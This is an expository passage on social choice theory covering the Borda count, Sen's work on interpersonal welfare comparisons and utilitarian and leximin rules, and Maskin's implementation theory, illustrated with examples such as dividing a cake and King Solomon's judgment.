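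A second district has 32 voters, all in the second camp. Eleven rank the bridge first, the tunnel second and the ferry third, while 21 rank the ferry first, the bridge second and the tunnel third. The bridge beats the ferry by one point in this district, so both districts rank the bridge first, the ferry second and the tunnel third. When the two districts count their votes together, the first camp favours the bridge by three points and the second favours the ferry by three. The ferry wins because the second camp is now the larger one, with 36 of the 63 voters. This result would be hard to justify to either district, which makes ranking consistency a fairly safe criterion to impose.

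The problem also arises only in elections with three candidates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that no such alternatives to the Borda count exist with four or more candidates and finitely many voters.

Maskin's proof uses the continuum of voters to guarantee that exact ties occur, and he left open whether the theorem holds for a finite electorate. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, showed that it does if continuity is replaced by a requirement that the rule not be overly sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

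### Near-duplicates, false rankings and majority winners

The Borda count depends heavily on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose three residents prefer the bridge to the ferry and two prefer the ferry, so the bridge wins. Then someone proposes a second ferry, slightly worse than the first:

| Number of residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bridge | Ferry | Second ferry |
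| 2 | Ferry | Second ferry | Bridge |

The ferry now wins with 12 points, against 11 for the bridge and 7 for the second ferry. Holliday and Pacuit use this pattern to show that a near-duplicate can decide an election under the Borda count. Anyone who can add options to the list can help an alternative by proposing inferior copies of it.

The second ferry looks very much like a spoiler, although Maskin holds that modified independence excludes spoilers. He uses the word for a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of everyone's list to the top of some, as Rubio did, whereas the second ferry changes the result from the middle of two lists. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that modified independence is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect against spoilers, and they are right in the ordinary sense of "spoiler".

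Near-duplicates also undermine the inference about strength of preference. Everyone knows the two ferries are similar, so they aren't exchangeable with the bridge. Ranking the second ferry below the first is no evidence of how much the two residents dislike the bridge. Exchangeability is reasonable when a society is choosing a rule for unknown future decisions, but much less reasonable once people can see the list or add to it.

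False rankings cause a similar problem, as Maskin's two profiles show. Suppose the second profile gives the voters' true rankings, so that y should win. The 45% can falsely put z above y, which produces the first profile and makes x the winner. If the 55% retaliate by putting z above x, y wins again with 210 points. But z, which everyone really ranks last, now comes second with 200, ahead of x with 190.

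The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no reasonable rule is entirely safe from such tactics. The Borda count makes them unusually simple, because a voter only needs to identify the main rival and rank that rival last. With three alternatives, the Borda count is strategy-proof essentially only on the domain of a Condorcet cycle, where voters can't change the number of places between two alternatives without also reversing their order.

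The Borda count can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In the first profile, y is the first choice of 55% of voters but loses to x. Holliday and Pacuit give a more extreme case, in which one voter ranks x above y with three other candidates between them, and three voters rank y directly above x. The first voter gives x a four-point lead, and the other three reduce it by only three points, so x finishes above y.

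A defender of the Borda count can answer that x is the better compromise in the first profile, because everyone ranks x first or second, while 45% of voters rank y last. The Borda count also never ranks a Condorcet winner last. Its ranking is the same as the ranking by total margin, which is the sum of a candidate's winning margins in head-to-head contests minus the sum of its losing margins. These totals sum to zero across the candidates, and a Condorcet winner's total is positive, so at least one other candidate must have a negative total and rank lower. For the same reason, a candidate who loses every contest can't come first.

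### A rival way to weaken independence

Holliday and Pacuit also think independence is too strong, but for a different reason. On their view, whether a given lead is enough for x to defeat y can depend on the rest of the election, especially on whether the majorities form a cycle.

If the town divides equally among Ann's, Ben's and Cara's rankings, the situation is symmetric, so no alternative can defeat another. Now suppose Cara's camp adopts Ann's ranking. Two thirds of the town then puts the bridge first, there is no cycle, and the bridge should defeat the ferry. But no one has changed the order of the bridge and the ferry or the number of alternatives between them, so modified independence requires a tie in both cases, as in the second step of Maskin's proof. Holliday and Pacuit make this objection with four candidates, but it also works with three.

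Their own criterion, coherent IIA, requires x's defeat of y to carry over from one election to another if everyone ranks x against y the same way in both and the second election is no more cyclic than the first. More exactly, the second election's head-to-head margins must be obtainable from the first's by removing candidates other than x and y, or by reducing or removing margins between other pairs.

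Holliday and Pacuit combine this with five milder criteria to get a rule called Split Cycle. It is the most decisive rule that satisfies all six, in the sense that every defeat under any other such rule is also a defeat under Split Cycle. In each majority cycle, it discards the win with the smallest margin, or all of the smallest wins if there is a tie. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated candidate can win. Suppose the bridge beats the ferry by five votes, the ferry beats the tunnel by seven, and the tunnel beats the bridge by three. Split Cycle discards the tunnel's win, so the bridge is undefeated and wins.

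Split Cycle always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and near-duplicates don't affect it the way they affect the Borda count. It chooses y in both of Maskin's profiles, and it chooses the bridge whether or not there is a second ferry. But it doesn't always give a full ranking or a single winner. With one voter in each camp, every win in Ann, Ben and Cara's cycle has the same margin, so the rule discards all three and needs a tiebreak. It also ignores how far apart a voter places two alternatives, which is the information Maskin wanted to use.

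### The Borda count and majority rule

The blog post *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) uses Maskin's theorem to argue for the Borda count in elections, reasoning that a voting system should rarely throw information away. Maskin himself, however, recommends deciding elections by head-to-head majorities, as in Condorcet voting. The Center for Effective Government's guide to Condorcet voting lists independence among the principles that support the method, but Maskin calls that criterion "unjustifiably stringent" in his paper on the Borda count.

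The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different settings. Majority rule satisfies Arrow's independence but gives up unrestricted domain, while the Borda count works for all possible rankings but violates Arrow's independence. Cycles are rare in political elections, so giving up unrestricted domain does little harm there. Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem on the robustness of majority rule also supports choosing it for elections. Elections also give candidates a reason to influence the list of candidates and voters a reason to misstate their rankings, and the Borda count is vulnerable to both.

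Maskin concedes that strength of preference may have no place in political elections, but notes that it is central to much of welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies. If an analyst compares a fixed list of policies using people's honest rankings, tactical voting matters much less, and ignoring strength of preference is harder to defend. The analyst would still have to keep near-duplicates off the list and guess from each person's ranking alone how much each policy matters to them.

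## Dividing a cake: what a rule may know about welfare

Suppose Hal, Ida and Jo share a cake, and each cares only about their own share. Hal has 10% of the cake, and Ida and Jo have 45% each. Ida proposes taking 6 percentage points from Hal and giving 3 each to herself and Jo. Under majority rule the proposal wins by two votes to one, and Hal ends up with 4%.

The vote would go the same way if Hal were the richest of the three:

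| | Hal | Ida | Jo | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal is poorest | 10 → 4 | 45 → 48 | 45 → 48 | 2 of 3 |
| Hal is richest | 80 → 74 | 10 → 13 | 10 → 13 | 2 of 3 |

If Ida or Jo were the poorest, the other two could take from her in the same way. Majority rule is also inconsistent here. After Hal's loss, he and Ida can take 6 points from Jo, which leaves shares of 7, 51 and 42. Hal and Jo can then take 6 points from Ida, which returns the shares to 10, 45 and 45.

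Sen has used the division of a cake more than once to explain what votes leave out. In both rows Hal prefers the existing shares and the other two prefer the change, so nobody could tell from the rankings who is badly off. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) concluded that voting rules are unsuited to questions of distribution.

Arrow's criteria also prevent the group from favouring the more equal division, even though it can see the shares. By the spreading argument in his proof, a subgroup that can decide one pair of alternatives can decide every pair, so if Ida and Jo can outvote Hal when he is rich, they can also outvote him when he is poor. This is a form of neutrality, a term Sen considers a "somewhat flattering name" for a restriction on information.

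### Which numbers mean something

Sen instead let a rule use numbers. The number uᵢ(x) is the welfare, or utility, of person i in alternative x. A social welfare functional turns a complete table of these numbers into one ranking of the alternatives for the group.

A table of utilities can contain more detail than anyone knows. If two tables differ only in ways that carry no information, the group's ranking should be the same for both, just as a weather forecast shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described conditions on a rule as ways of making some kinds of information "inadmissible" by requiring the answer to stay the same when that information changes.

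In the next table, φ stands for any increasing function, α for any number and β for any positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number can differ from person to person.

| Kind of utility | Rescaling that must not affect the answer | What a rule can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | uᵢ becomes φᵢ(uᵢ) | Each person's ranking |
| Cardinal | uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βᵢuᵢ | Also whether one of a person's gains is larger than another of their gains |
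| Level-comparable | uᵢ becomes φ(uᵢ) | Each person's ranking, and who is better off than whom |
| Unit-comparable | uᵢ becomes αᵢ + βuᵢ | Whether one person gains more than another loses |
| Fully comparable | uᵢ becomes α + βuᵢ | Comparisons of both levels and gains |

A rule that must ignore more rescalings can use less information. Arrow's rules are in the first row, which allows any rescaling of each person's welfare numbers that preserves their order.

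### Why strength of feeling is not enough

Rankings omit how strongly people feel, so it is natural to expect that cardinal utilities would avoid Arrow's result. Sen proved in 1970 that they don't, as long as nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. Adding up utilities, for instance, stops making sense:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Hal | 6 | 2 |
| Ida | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 |
| Ida on a scale three times as large | 9 | 15 |
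| New sum | 15 | 17 |

The first sum favours x and the second favours y, although the only change is the unit used to measure Ida's welfare. Without comparisons between people, no unit is the right one.

The same problem affects every other rule that satisfies independence. Such a rule must rank x and y from two numbers per person, and rescaling can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Ida's 3 and 5 become 0 and 100 if we multiply by 50 and subtract 150. The rule can therefore use only which of a person's two numbers is larger, and a ranking already gives that information.

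A third alternative would help to measure the gap. If Ida gives z a 4, then z is halfway between x and y on any of her scales. But independence doesn't let z affect the ranking of x and y. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) explains why loosening independence slightly makes no difference. Suppose the ranking of any three alternatives may depend on everyone's utilities for all three. Then the ranking of x and y can depend only on utilities for x, y and z. For any fourth alternative w, it can also depend only on utilities for x, y and w. It therefore can't depend on utilities for z or w.

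A rule therefore has to give up independence to use cardinal utilities. It could set each person's utility at 1 for their best alternative and 0 for their worst, then add up the utilities. Changing someone's worst alternative would then change how much their other preferences count. The method also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Maskin's defence of the Borda count, which infers strength of preference from rankings, also had to weaken independence.

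### Comparing gains

Comparing welfare between people does avoid the impossibility. The results below all assume at least three alternatives, a rule that handles every possible table of utilities, anonymity, independence restated for utilities, and the strong Pareto principle. Under this principle, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, and two alternatives tie if everyone is equally well off in both.

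D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that with unit-comparable utilities, only the utilitarian rule, which ranks alternatives by total welfare, satisfies these conditions. The proof is short for two people. Suppose x gives Hal 10 and Ida 4, while y gives them 7 each, so the totals are equal. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can subtract 7 from all of Hal's numbers and 4 from all of Ida's. Now x gives them 3 and 0, and y gives them 0 and 3. These are the same two numbers with the names exchanged, so by anonymity x and y tie. Alternatives with equal totals always tie for this reason, and the strong Pareto principle then ranks a larger total above a smaller one.

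To apply the rule to the cake, we need to know how welfare depends on shares. Sen (1974) assumed that everyone likes more cake but gains less from each further slice. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone's welfare is the square root of their share. The proposal to take from Hal when he is poorest would lower total welfare from 16.6 to 15.9, and the proposal to take from him when he is richest would raise it from 15.3 to 15.8. The rule therefore distinguishes two cases that majority rule treats the same.

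But it does so only because the extra cake is worth less to the rich. The utilitarian rule gives no weight to how welfare is distributed. Sen's standard counterexample is a person who gets less welfare from any given income because of a disability. Suppose Hal gets half as much welfare as the others from the same share. Because of his disability, total welfare is then highest when he has about 11% of the cake and the others have about 44% each, which is almost the division we started from.

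### Favouring the worst off

The leximin rule compares the worst-off person in one alternative with the worst-off person in the other, whoever they are, and ranks the alternative whose worst-off person is better off higher. If the two are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off people, and so on. Sen formulated it with John Rawls's work on justice in mind. In the example with the disability, it would give Hal two thirds of the cake and the others a sixth each, which makes all three equally well off.

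D'Aspremont and Gevers characterise leximin using an argument they credit to Peter Hammond. They add one equity condition to the common list. It applies when two people disagree about whether x or y is better, everyone else is as well off under x as under y, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both. The group must then side with the worse-off person.

Applying this condition repeatedly can have drastic effects, even though each application concerns only two people. Suppose the welfare levels of Hal, Ida and Jo are 1, 50 and 50. By the equity condition, it would be better if Hal had 1.5 and Ida had 3. It would be better still if Hal then had 2 and Jo also had 3. The group must therefore prefer levels of 2, 3 and 3 to the original ones, although two people lose nearly everything for Hal to gain one unit.

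Leximin also follows from restricting information. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that when only utility levels can be compared between people, leximin is the only rule that satisfies the common conditions and two further requirements. The first is separability, under which people whose welfare is the same in every alternative can't affect the ranking, whatever their level of welfare. The second excludes the reverse of leximin, which gives priority to the best off.

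This is because levels show who is worse off but not how much anyone gains or loses. Suppose Hal would gain by moving from 1 to 2, and Ida would lose by moving from 10 to 9. An increasing function can turn 1, 2, 10 and 9 into 1, 2, 1,000 and 3, so a rule that favors Hal in the first case must also favor him in the second, where Ida loses 997. The rule can't reject a change because someone would lose too much. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare this with Arrow's theorem, except that the dictator is the lowest position rather than a named person.

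Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* derives leximin from closely related axioms. None of these derivations establishes that leximin is just. Someone who finds the example with levels of 2, 3 and 3 unacceptable can reject the equity condition, or insist that a rule should take some account of the size of gains.

### Maskin's theorem on utilitarianism

In each of the two characterisations by d'Aspremont and Gevers, the rule can use only some of the information about welfare. Anyone who can tell that Hal gains more than Ida loses can probably also tell which of them is worse off, so it seems artificial to permit only one of these comparisons. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought full comparability was the natural assumption and asked which rules would remain under it.

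Maskin (1978), in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies the common conditions, separability, continuity and full comparability. Continuity requires alternatives that are nearly the same for everyone to have nearly the same relation to all others. Leximin violates it. With two people, leximin ranks welfare levels of 1.01 and 3 above levels of 1 and 50, and still does if we replace 1.01 with 1.0001. If we replace it with exactly 1, the ranking reverses.

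The proof has four steps:

1. By independence, the strong Pareto principle and continuity, some continuous function of people's welfare levels gives the group's ranking.
2. By separability, that function is a sum with one term for each person. This uses a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu.
3. By anonymity, welfare enters every term through the same function g.
4. By full comparability, g must be a straight line, so the rule adds up welfare itself.

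The last step excludes the most obvious compromise between total welfare and equality. Suppose the group adds the square roots of people's welfare levels, so that gains count for more when they go to someone worse off. Levels of 0 and 4 then tie with levels of 1 and 1, since both sums are 2. If we add 5 to everyone's welfare, the levels become 5 and 9 in the first alternative and 6 and 6 in the second. The sums are now 5.24 and 4.90, so the first alternative ranks higher, even though the zero is arbitrary under full comparability and moving it should not affect the ranking. Maskin proved that whatever curved function of welfare the group adds, some change of zero and unit will alter the ranking.

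A different compromise does survive these changes. It counts the worst-off person's welfare twice and everyone else's once, but it fails separability. Suppose Hal and Ida each have welfare 2 in x, and have 1 and 3.5 in y, while Jo has the same level in both. If Jo has 10, x wins by 16 to 15.5, but if she has 0, y wins by 4.5 to 4. The result depends on Jo's level even though the choice doesn't affect her. This is less clearly a serious fault than the theorem makes it look, since someone who cares about the worst off has a reason to ask who that is.

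Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that even full comparability excludes a lot. If a rule treats welfare levels of 10 and 10 as equal in value to 8 and 14, it must also treat them as equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18, because these pairs are rescalings of the same comparison. So the rule can't give more weight to inequality as inequality grows, and it can't take account of whether everyone is rich or everyone is poor.

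Maskin conceded part of this. He cited Sen's suggestion that for some problems there may be a level of welfare "below which misery dominates", and accepted that full comparability would then be too strong. If zero marks such a level and only the unit is arbitrary, the sum of square roots again gives consistent answers for people above that level. His theorem is therefore a good argument for utilitarianism only if no level of welfare is meaningful in itself, and most people who worry about poverty think that one is.

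Adding more conditions doesn't help either, because Maskin's conditions already leave only the utilitarian rule. That rule violates Hammond's equity condition, so adding it leaves no rule. In his Nobel lecture, Sen called this kind of reasoning "brinkmanship". A theorem that singles out one rule has to eliminate all the others, so adding any condition that the remaining rule violates produces an impossibility.

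### Comparing people roughly

Sen didn't think comparisons of people's welfare had to be exact. His example is the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. We can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, without knowing how to convert one person's welfare into another's.

Under partial comparability, we allow a range of weights for converting people's utilities into a common unit, and rank x above y only if x has the larger weighted total for every set of weights in the range. If the range includes all positive weights, only changes that hurt nobody count as improvements. If the range contains only one set of weights, we can compare every pair of alternatives.

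If welfare in the cake example equals the square root of a person's percentage share, Hal loses 1.16 units when he goes from 10% to 4%, while Ida and Jo gain 0.44 between them. The proposal could be an improvement only if their units counted for at least 2.6 times as much as his. Someone can therefore reject it while believing only that nobody's unit counts for more than twice as much as anyone else's.

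Now suppose Hal has 40% and the others have 30% each, and the proposal is again to move 6 points from Hal to the others. His loss is 0.49 and their combined gain is 0.53, so a small difference in weights would reverse the answer. With the same range of weights, the group has no ranking of these two alternatives. This approach gives up Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking, but only where the comparison is close.

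### Can anyone know how well off other people are?

Utilitarian economists compared people's welfare freely until the 1930s, when the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons had no scientific basis, since "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow agreed, writing in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Economists gave up the comparisons and kept mainly the Pareto principle, rather than criticising utilitarianism for ignoring distribution, as Rawls later did. The principle hardly helps in dividing the cake, since switching between any two divisions of the whole cake makes someone worse off, and even giving all of it to Ida is efficient.

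Sen answered Robbins by citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. If Davidson was right, Robbins's argument would undermine ordinary knowledge of other minds too. Sen also stressed that many decisions need only rough comparisons, as the case of Nero suggests.

Robbins could still reply that our confidence about Nero is a value judgment, not an observation. But people's value judgments differ, so the group would have to combine them, and Sen noted that comparing welfare then starts to look like a social choice problem itself. If some people are in fact more miserable than others, we should instead look for evidence, and different conditions would be appropriate.

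The case against taking cake from Hal doesn't require an exact rate of exchange between two people's feelings, which Robbins was probably right to say no observation can fix. Refusing to compare their feelings isn't neutral, and d'Aspremont and Gevers call it "potentially quite dangerous from the point of view of equity". If a rule uses only each person's rankings, Hal's loss of more than half his cake counts the same as Ida's small gain.

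### What welfare leaves out

Sen also argued that even complete information about welfare may not be enough for a rule. Independence and the strong Pareto principle together imply welfarism, the view that only how well off each person is in an alternative matters. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits this result to Sen and to d'Aspremont and Gevers.

To see why, suppose x and y give everyone the same welfare in one table as w and z, respectively, do in another. Consider a third table in which all four options keep these welfare levels, so x matches w for everyone and y matches z. By the strong Pareto principle, x ties with w and y ties with z in this table, so x ranks above y exactly when w ranks above z. By independence, x and y rank the same way here as in the first table, and w and z rank the same way as in the second. So x ranks above y in the first table exactly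 when w ranks above z in the second.

Suppose Hal loses 4 units of welfare and Ida gains 6, in one case because of a tax and in the other because Ida enjoys tormenting him. If the welfare levels are the same in both cases, a welfarist rule must approve both or neither. Such a rule also can't consider Lewd's claim to read his book, except through the effect on welfare.

Roberts showed that, even without the Pareto principle, a rule can't combine welfare with other information, such as rights, unless levels of welfare are comparable. If only levels are comparable, the rule still can't give independent weights to different considerations. A group that wants to balance rights against welfare therefore needs to know more about welfare.

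Sen's other concern was that people adapt to deprivation. A survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, found that widows hardly ever reported "indifferent health", while widowers often did. People in the Indian states with the worst health care and schooling typically reported the least illness, and people in Kerala, one of the best-provided states, reported the most. If Hal has got used to his 10% and says he is content, a rule that relies on reported satisfaction may not identify him as the worst off.

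Rawls avoided this problem by comparing resources, such as income, that are useful to people whatever their aims. But a person who needs kidney dialysis can have an income above the poverty line and still be badly deprived. Sen proposed comparing capabilities, people's real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. The formal results can still apply, because the numbers in the table don't have to represent happiness. Leximin, for example, could favour the person with the fewest opportunities. But people would first have to decide how much health counts against education or mobility, and Sen expected them to agree only partially.

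The choice of information also affects how governments measure poverty. The traditional measure counts the people below a poverty line. If the line is at 20% of the cake, the count is one both before and after Ida's proposal, although Hal loses more than half of his share. Sen developed measures that also depend on how far below the line people are and how deprivation is distributed among them.

In practice, Sen was willing to use whatever evidence was available, including income when there was nothing better. Data on undernutrition, illiteracy and mortality have the further advantage of depending less on what people say about themselves. If the group instead asks Hal, Ida and Jo how much a slice of cake matters to them and adds up the answers, each has a reason to exaggerate.

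## Solomon's judgment: Maskin's theorem on rules and strategic behaviour

Hal, Ida and Jo can exaggerate how much each slice matters to them because whoever divides the cake has no other way to find out. In many group decisions, as in this one, the people who know the relevant facts also have a stake in the result. In the 1970s, Maskin worked out which social choice rules a group can still carry out when everyone acts in their own interest.

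The Conversation's *Borrowing from King Solomon* retells an early case from the Bible as a problem of this kind. Two women come before King Solomon with a living baby and a dead one, and each claims the living baby is hers. Solomon orders his men to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give the child to the other, who tells him to go ahead and cut. Solomon decides the first woman is the mother and gives her the child.

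Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, sets out the story formally. Both women, whom we can call Kay and Lea, know who the mother is, but Solomon doesn't. The mother would rather lose the child than see it cut, and the impostor would rather see it cut than lose it. This gives two possible situations:

| Situation | Woman | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
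| Kay is the mother | Kay | Kay gets the child | Lea gets the child | Solomon cuts the child |
| | Lea | Lea gets the child | Solomon cuts the child | Kay gets the child |
| Lea is the mother | Kay | Kay gets the child | Solomon cuts the child | Lea gets the child |
| | Lea | Lea gets the child | Kay gets the child | Solomon cuts the child |

Solomon's social choice rule is to give the child to its mother. His difficulty is that he doesn't know which situation he is in.

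### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

A mechanism is a set of rules for a game, specifying which messages each person may send and which outcome each combination of messages yields. In the mechanism Solomon announced, as Serrano describes it, each woman names the mother. If they name the same woman, she gets the child, and if they disagree, Solomon cuts the child.

Suppose Kay is the mother. Whatever Kay does, Lea does best by naming herself. If Kay also names Lea, Lea gets the child, and if Kay names herself, Solomon cuts the child, which Lea prefers to Kay having it. Kay can then save the child only by naming Lea. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both women to name Lea, which gives the child to the impostor.

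Solomon got the right result by breaking his own rules. When the real mother gave up her claim, both women agreed that the impostor should have the child, but he gave it to the mother. Serrano calls this cheating. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, adds that the trick relied on the women being shortsighted. If both had known what Solomon would do, each would have named the other as the mother.

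A worse threat helps a little. Serrano includes a fourth outcome, death for everyone, which both women rank last in both situations. If disagreement leads to this outcome, telling the truth becomes an equilibrium, because neither woman would contradict the other. But a shared lie is also an equilibrium, because if both name the impostor as the mother, neither gains by switching to the truth on her own.

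With three or more people, a judge can make truthful reporting an equilibrium without using a threat. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, consider a mechanism in which everyone reports the whole situation and the judge ignores a single dissenter. Nobody can change the outcome alone, so a unanimous true report is an equilibrium, but so is every unanimous false one.

Maskin's standard is therefore stricter. A mechanism implements a social choice rule in Nash equilibrium if, in every situation, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the alternatives that the rule picks.

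Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives an example that meets this standard. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, here called Mia and Ned. Mia cares mostly about convenience and Ned about safety. Their rankings of the fuels also depend on whether they give more weight to the present or the future. They know which, but the authority doesn't.

| Weight on | Mia's ranking | Ned's ranking | Authority's choice |
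|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Gas, oil, coal, nuclear | Nuclear, oil, coal, gas | Oil |
| The future | Nuclear, gas, coal, oil | Oil, gas, coal, nuclear | Gas |

The authority wants the fuel that both consumers rank first or second. It can't simply ask them which situation they are in and flip a coin if they disagree. Mia prefers gas to oil in both situations, so she would always say "the future", and Ned would always say "the present". Instead, the authority lets Mia choose a row and Ned a column, without seeing each other's choice:

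| | Ned chooses left | Ned chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Mia chooses top | Oil | Coal |
| Mia chooses bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

If they give more weight to the present, Ned does better choosing left whatever Mia does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Mia then chooses top, because she prefers oil to nuclear. If they give more weight to the future, Mia does better choosing bottom whatever Ned does, and Ned then chooses right, because he prefers gas to nuclear. In each situation, the only equilibrium gives the fuel the authority wants.

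### Maskin monotonicity

Maskin found the condition that distinguishes the energy authority's rule from Solomon's. Maskin monotonicity requires that a chosen alternative stay chosen when rankings change, provided it does not fall relative to any other alternative in anyone's ranking. This applies however the other alternatives are reordered among themselves, which makes the condition much more demanding than it first appears.

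The energy rule satisfies monotonicity. Oil is the choice in the first situation but not in the second, and it falls below coal and nuclear in Mia's ranking from the first to the second. Gas is the choice in the second situation but not in the first, and it falls below coal and nuclear in Ned's ranking from the second to the first.

Every rule that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium must be Maskin monotonic. The proof takes three steps:

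1. Suppose the rule picks an alternative x in one situation. An implementing mechanism must have an equilibrium there with outcome x. Each person, by changing only their own message, can reach only outcomes they like no better than x.
2. Now suppose the situation changes, but x falls against nothing in anyone's ranking. Everything each person could reach is still no better for them than x, so the same messages are still an equilibrium.
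3. The outcome x is therefore an equilibrium outcome in the new situation too. Since the mechanism implements the rule, the rule must pick x there as well.

Solomon's rule fails this test. When Kay is the mother, it gives her the child. If Lea is the mother instead, Kay still ranks "Kay gets the child" first, and Lea now ranks it above cutting the child rather than below. Because this outcome has not fallen relative to any other in either woman's ranking, a monotonic rule would still give the child to Kay, but Solomon's rule gives the child to Lea.

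No mechanism of this kind can therefore help Solomon. Any messages that let Kay keep the child in equilibrium when she is the mother would also let her keep it when Lea is the mother. Kay wants the child just as much in the second case, and Lea has even less reason to change her message, because she now fears for the child's life. The possible outcome in which everyone dies doesn't change this, because both women rank it last in either case.

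### Maskin's mechanism, rule by rule

Maskin also proved a partial converse. If there are at least three people, every rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power has a mechanism that implements it. No veto power means that if all people but one rank an alternative top, it must be among those the rule chooses. When people divide a cake, this condition always holds, because each person wants the whole cake and so no two share a favourite division.

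Maskin circulated the theorem in 1977, with an incomplete proof of this second half, and published it in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). Several economists supplied full proofs in the 1980s, all by building a mechanism that works for any rule meeting the two conditions.

To see how it works, suppose that Oli, Pat and Quinn must choose a bridge, a ferry or a tunnel. Everyone sees the ferry as the middle option, so nobody ranks it last, and there is always a Condorcet winner. The town wants to choose that winner. Two of the possible situations are:

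| Situation | Oli | Pat | Quinn | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bridge, ferry, tunnel | Ferry, bridge, tunnel | Tunnel, ferry, bridge | Ferry |
| B | Bridge, ferry, tunnel | Bridge, ferry, tunnel | Tunnel, ferry, bridge | Bridge |

Each resident reports a situation (everyone's rankings, including their own), proposes an alternative and names a whole number. Three rules determine the outcome.

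**Rule 1** says that if everyone reports the same situation and proposes the same alternative, that alternative is the outcome, provided the social choice rule picks it in the reported situation. Honest agreement can then produce the right result, as when all three report A in situation A and propose the ferry.

**Rule 2.** If all but one person agree in this way, the dissenter gets their proposed alternative only if the dissenter would like it no better than the others' proposal in the situation the others report. Otherwise, the others' proposal is chosen.

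This rule protects a true consensus. In situation A, Oli would like to replace the ferry with the bridge. But the others report, correctly, that he prefers the bridge, so he can't have it. He could have the tunnel, which he doesn't want.

The same rule gives someone a reason to depart from a false consensus. Suppose the real situation is B, but everyone reports A and proposes the ferry. Pat can now propose the bridge. In situation A, Pat would like the bridge less than the ferry, so rule 2 grants the proposal. Pat prefers the bridge in situation B, so the false report isn't an equilibrium.

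Monotonicity guarantees that somebody will be in Pat's position. If the social choice rule wouldn't pick the ferry in the real situation, somebody's real ranking must place the ferry lower relative to some alternative than their reported ranking does. That person can ask for the alternative and get it.

**Rule 3.** In every other case, the resident who names the largest number gets the alternative they propose, with a fixed order to settle ties. This removes bad equilibria in which people disagree. Anyone who isn't getting their favourite can get it by naming a larger number, so an equilibrium under rule 3 must give everyone their favourite.

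Rule 3 also limits the equilibria under rule 2. Any player other than the dissenter can break away too and start the contest over numbers, so an equilibrium under rule 2 must give all these players their favourite outcome. No veto power then ensures that the social choice rule picks that outcome.

The mechanism needs at least three people because rule 2 depends on knowing who the dissenter is. With only two people, a disagreement doesn't show which one is the dissenter.

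### The exact condition

*Nash implementation with lottery mechanisms* (Bochet, 2006) uses an example of Maskin's to show what goes wrong when a rule violates no veto power. Suppose now that residents can have any strict rankings, and that the town chooses between the bridge and the ferry by majority. It also chooses the tunnel, but only if all three residents rank it first. This rule is monotonic, but it violates no veto power because the tunnel isn't chosen when only two residents rank it first.

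Suppose Oli really ranks the ferry first, the tunnel second and the bridge last, while Pat and Quinn both rank the tunnel first, the bridge second and the ferry last. The rule picks the bridge. But Pat and Quinn can propose the bridge while falsely reporting that Oli ranks the tunnel last, and Oli can dissent by proposing the tunnel. Rule 2 grants it because, according to their report, Oli likes the tunnel less than the bridge. Pat and Quinn now have their favourite, and Oli can switch only to the bridge, which he likes less. This is therefore an equilibrium, but its outcome is the tunnel instead of the bridge.

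The remedy is to stop Oli from getting the tunnel under rule 2. John Moore and Rafael Repullo found the exact condition for implementation in 1990, and Maskin and Sjostrom explain it through changes like this one. We first remove from each possible dissenter's options the "awkward" ones, which could create a bad equilibrium like the one above. A chosen alternative must then stay chosen when preferences change, unless it falls below one of a person's remaining options in that person's ranking. With at least three people and all strict rankings possible, this condition is necessary and sufficient for implementation. The bridge-and-ferry rule meets it, so the "no veto power" condition isn't necessary.

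The test is simpler for ordinary voting methods. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that when there are at least three people and all strict rankings are possible, a mechanism can implement a neutral rule if and only if the rule is Maskin monotonic.

### Which voting rules pass

Plurality rule violates monotonicity, as the Republican primary shows. Trump wins with 40% of first places. Suppose Rubio's supporters move Kasich from second place to first and leave Trump last. No voter has lowered Trump relative to another candidate, but Kasich now has 60% of first places and wins. Instant runoff fails in the same way if Rubio's and Kasich's groups swap sizes.

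The Borda count violates Maskin monotonicity on the two profiles that Maskin used to defend it. When 45% of voters swap y and z, both of which they rank below x, the winner changes from x to y, although no voter has lowered x relative to any other option. Therefore, a method that lets the position of z affect the choice between x and y in this way, as Maskin wanted, can't be Maskin monotonic.

The Borda count can also violate no veto power when there are more alternatives than voters. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives. One puts x first and y last, and the other two put y first and x second. Then x wins by 10 points to 9, although two of the three voters put y first.

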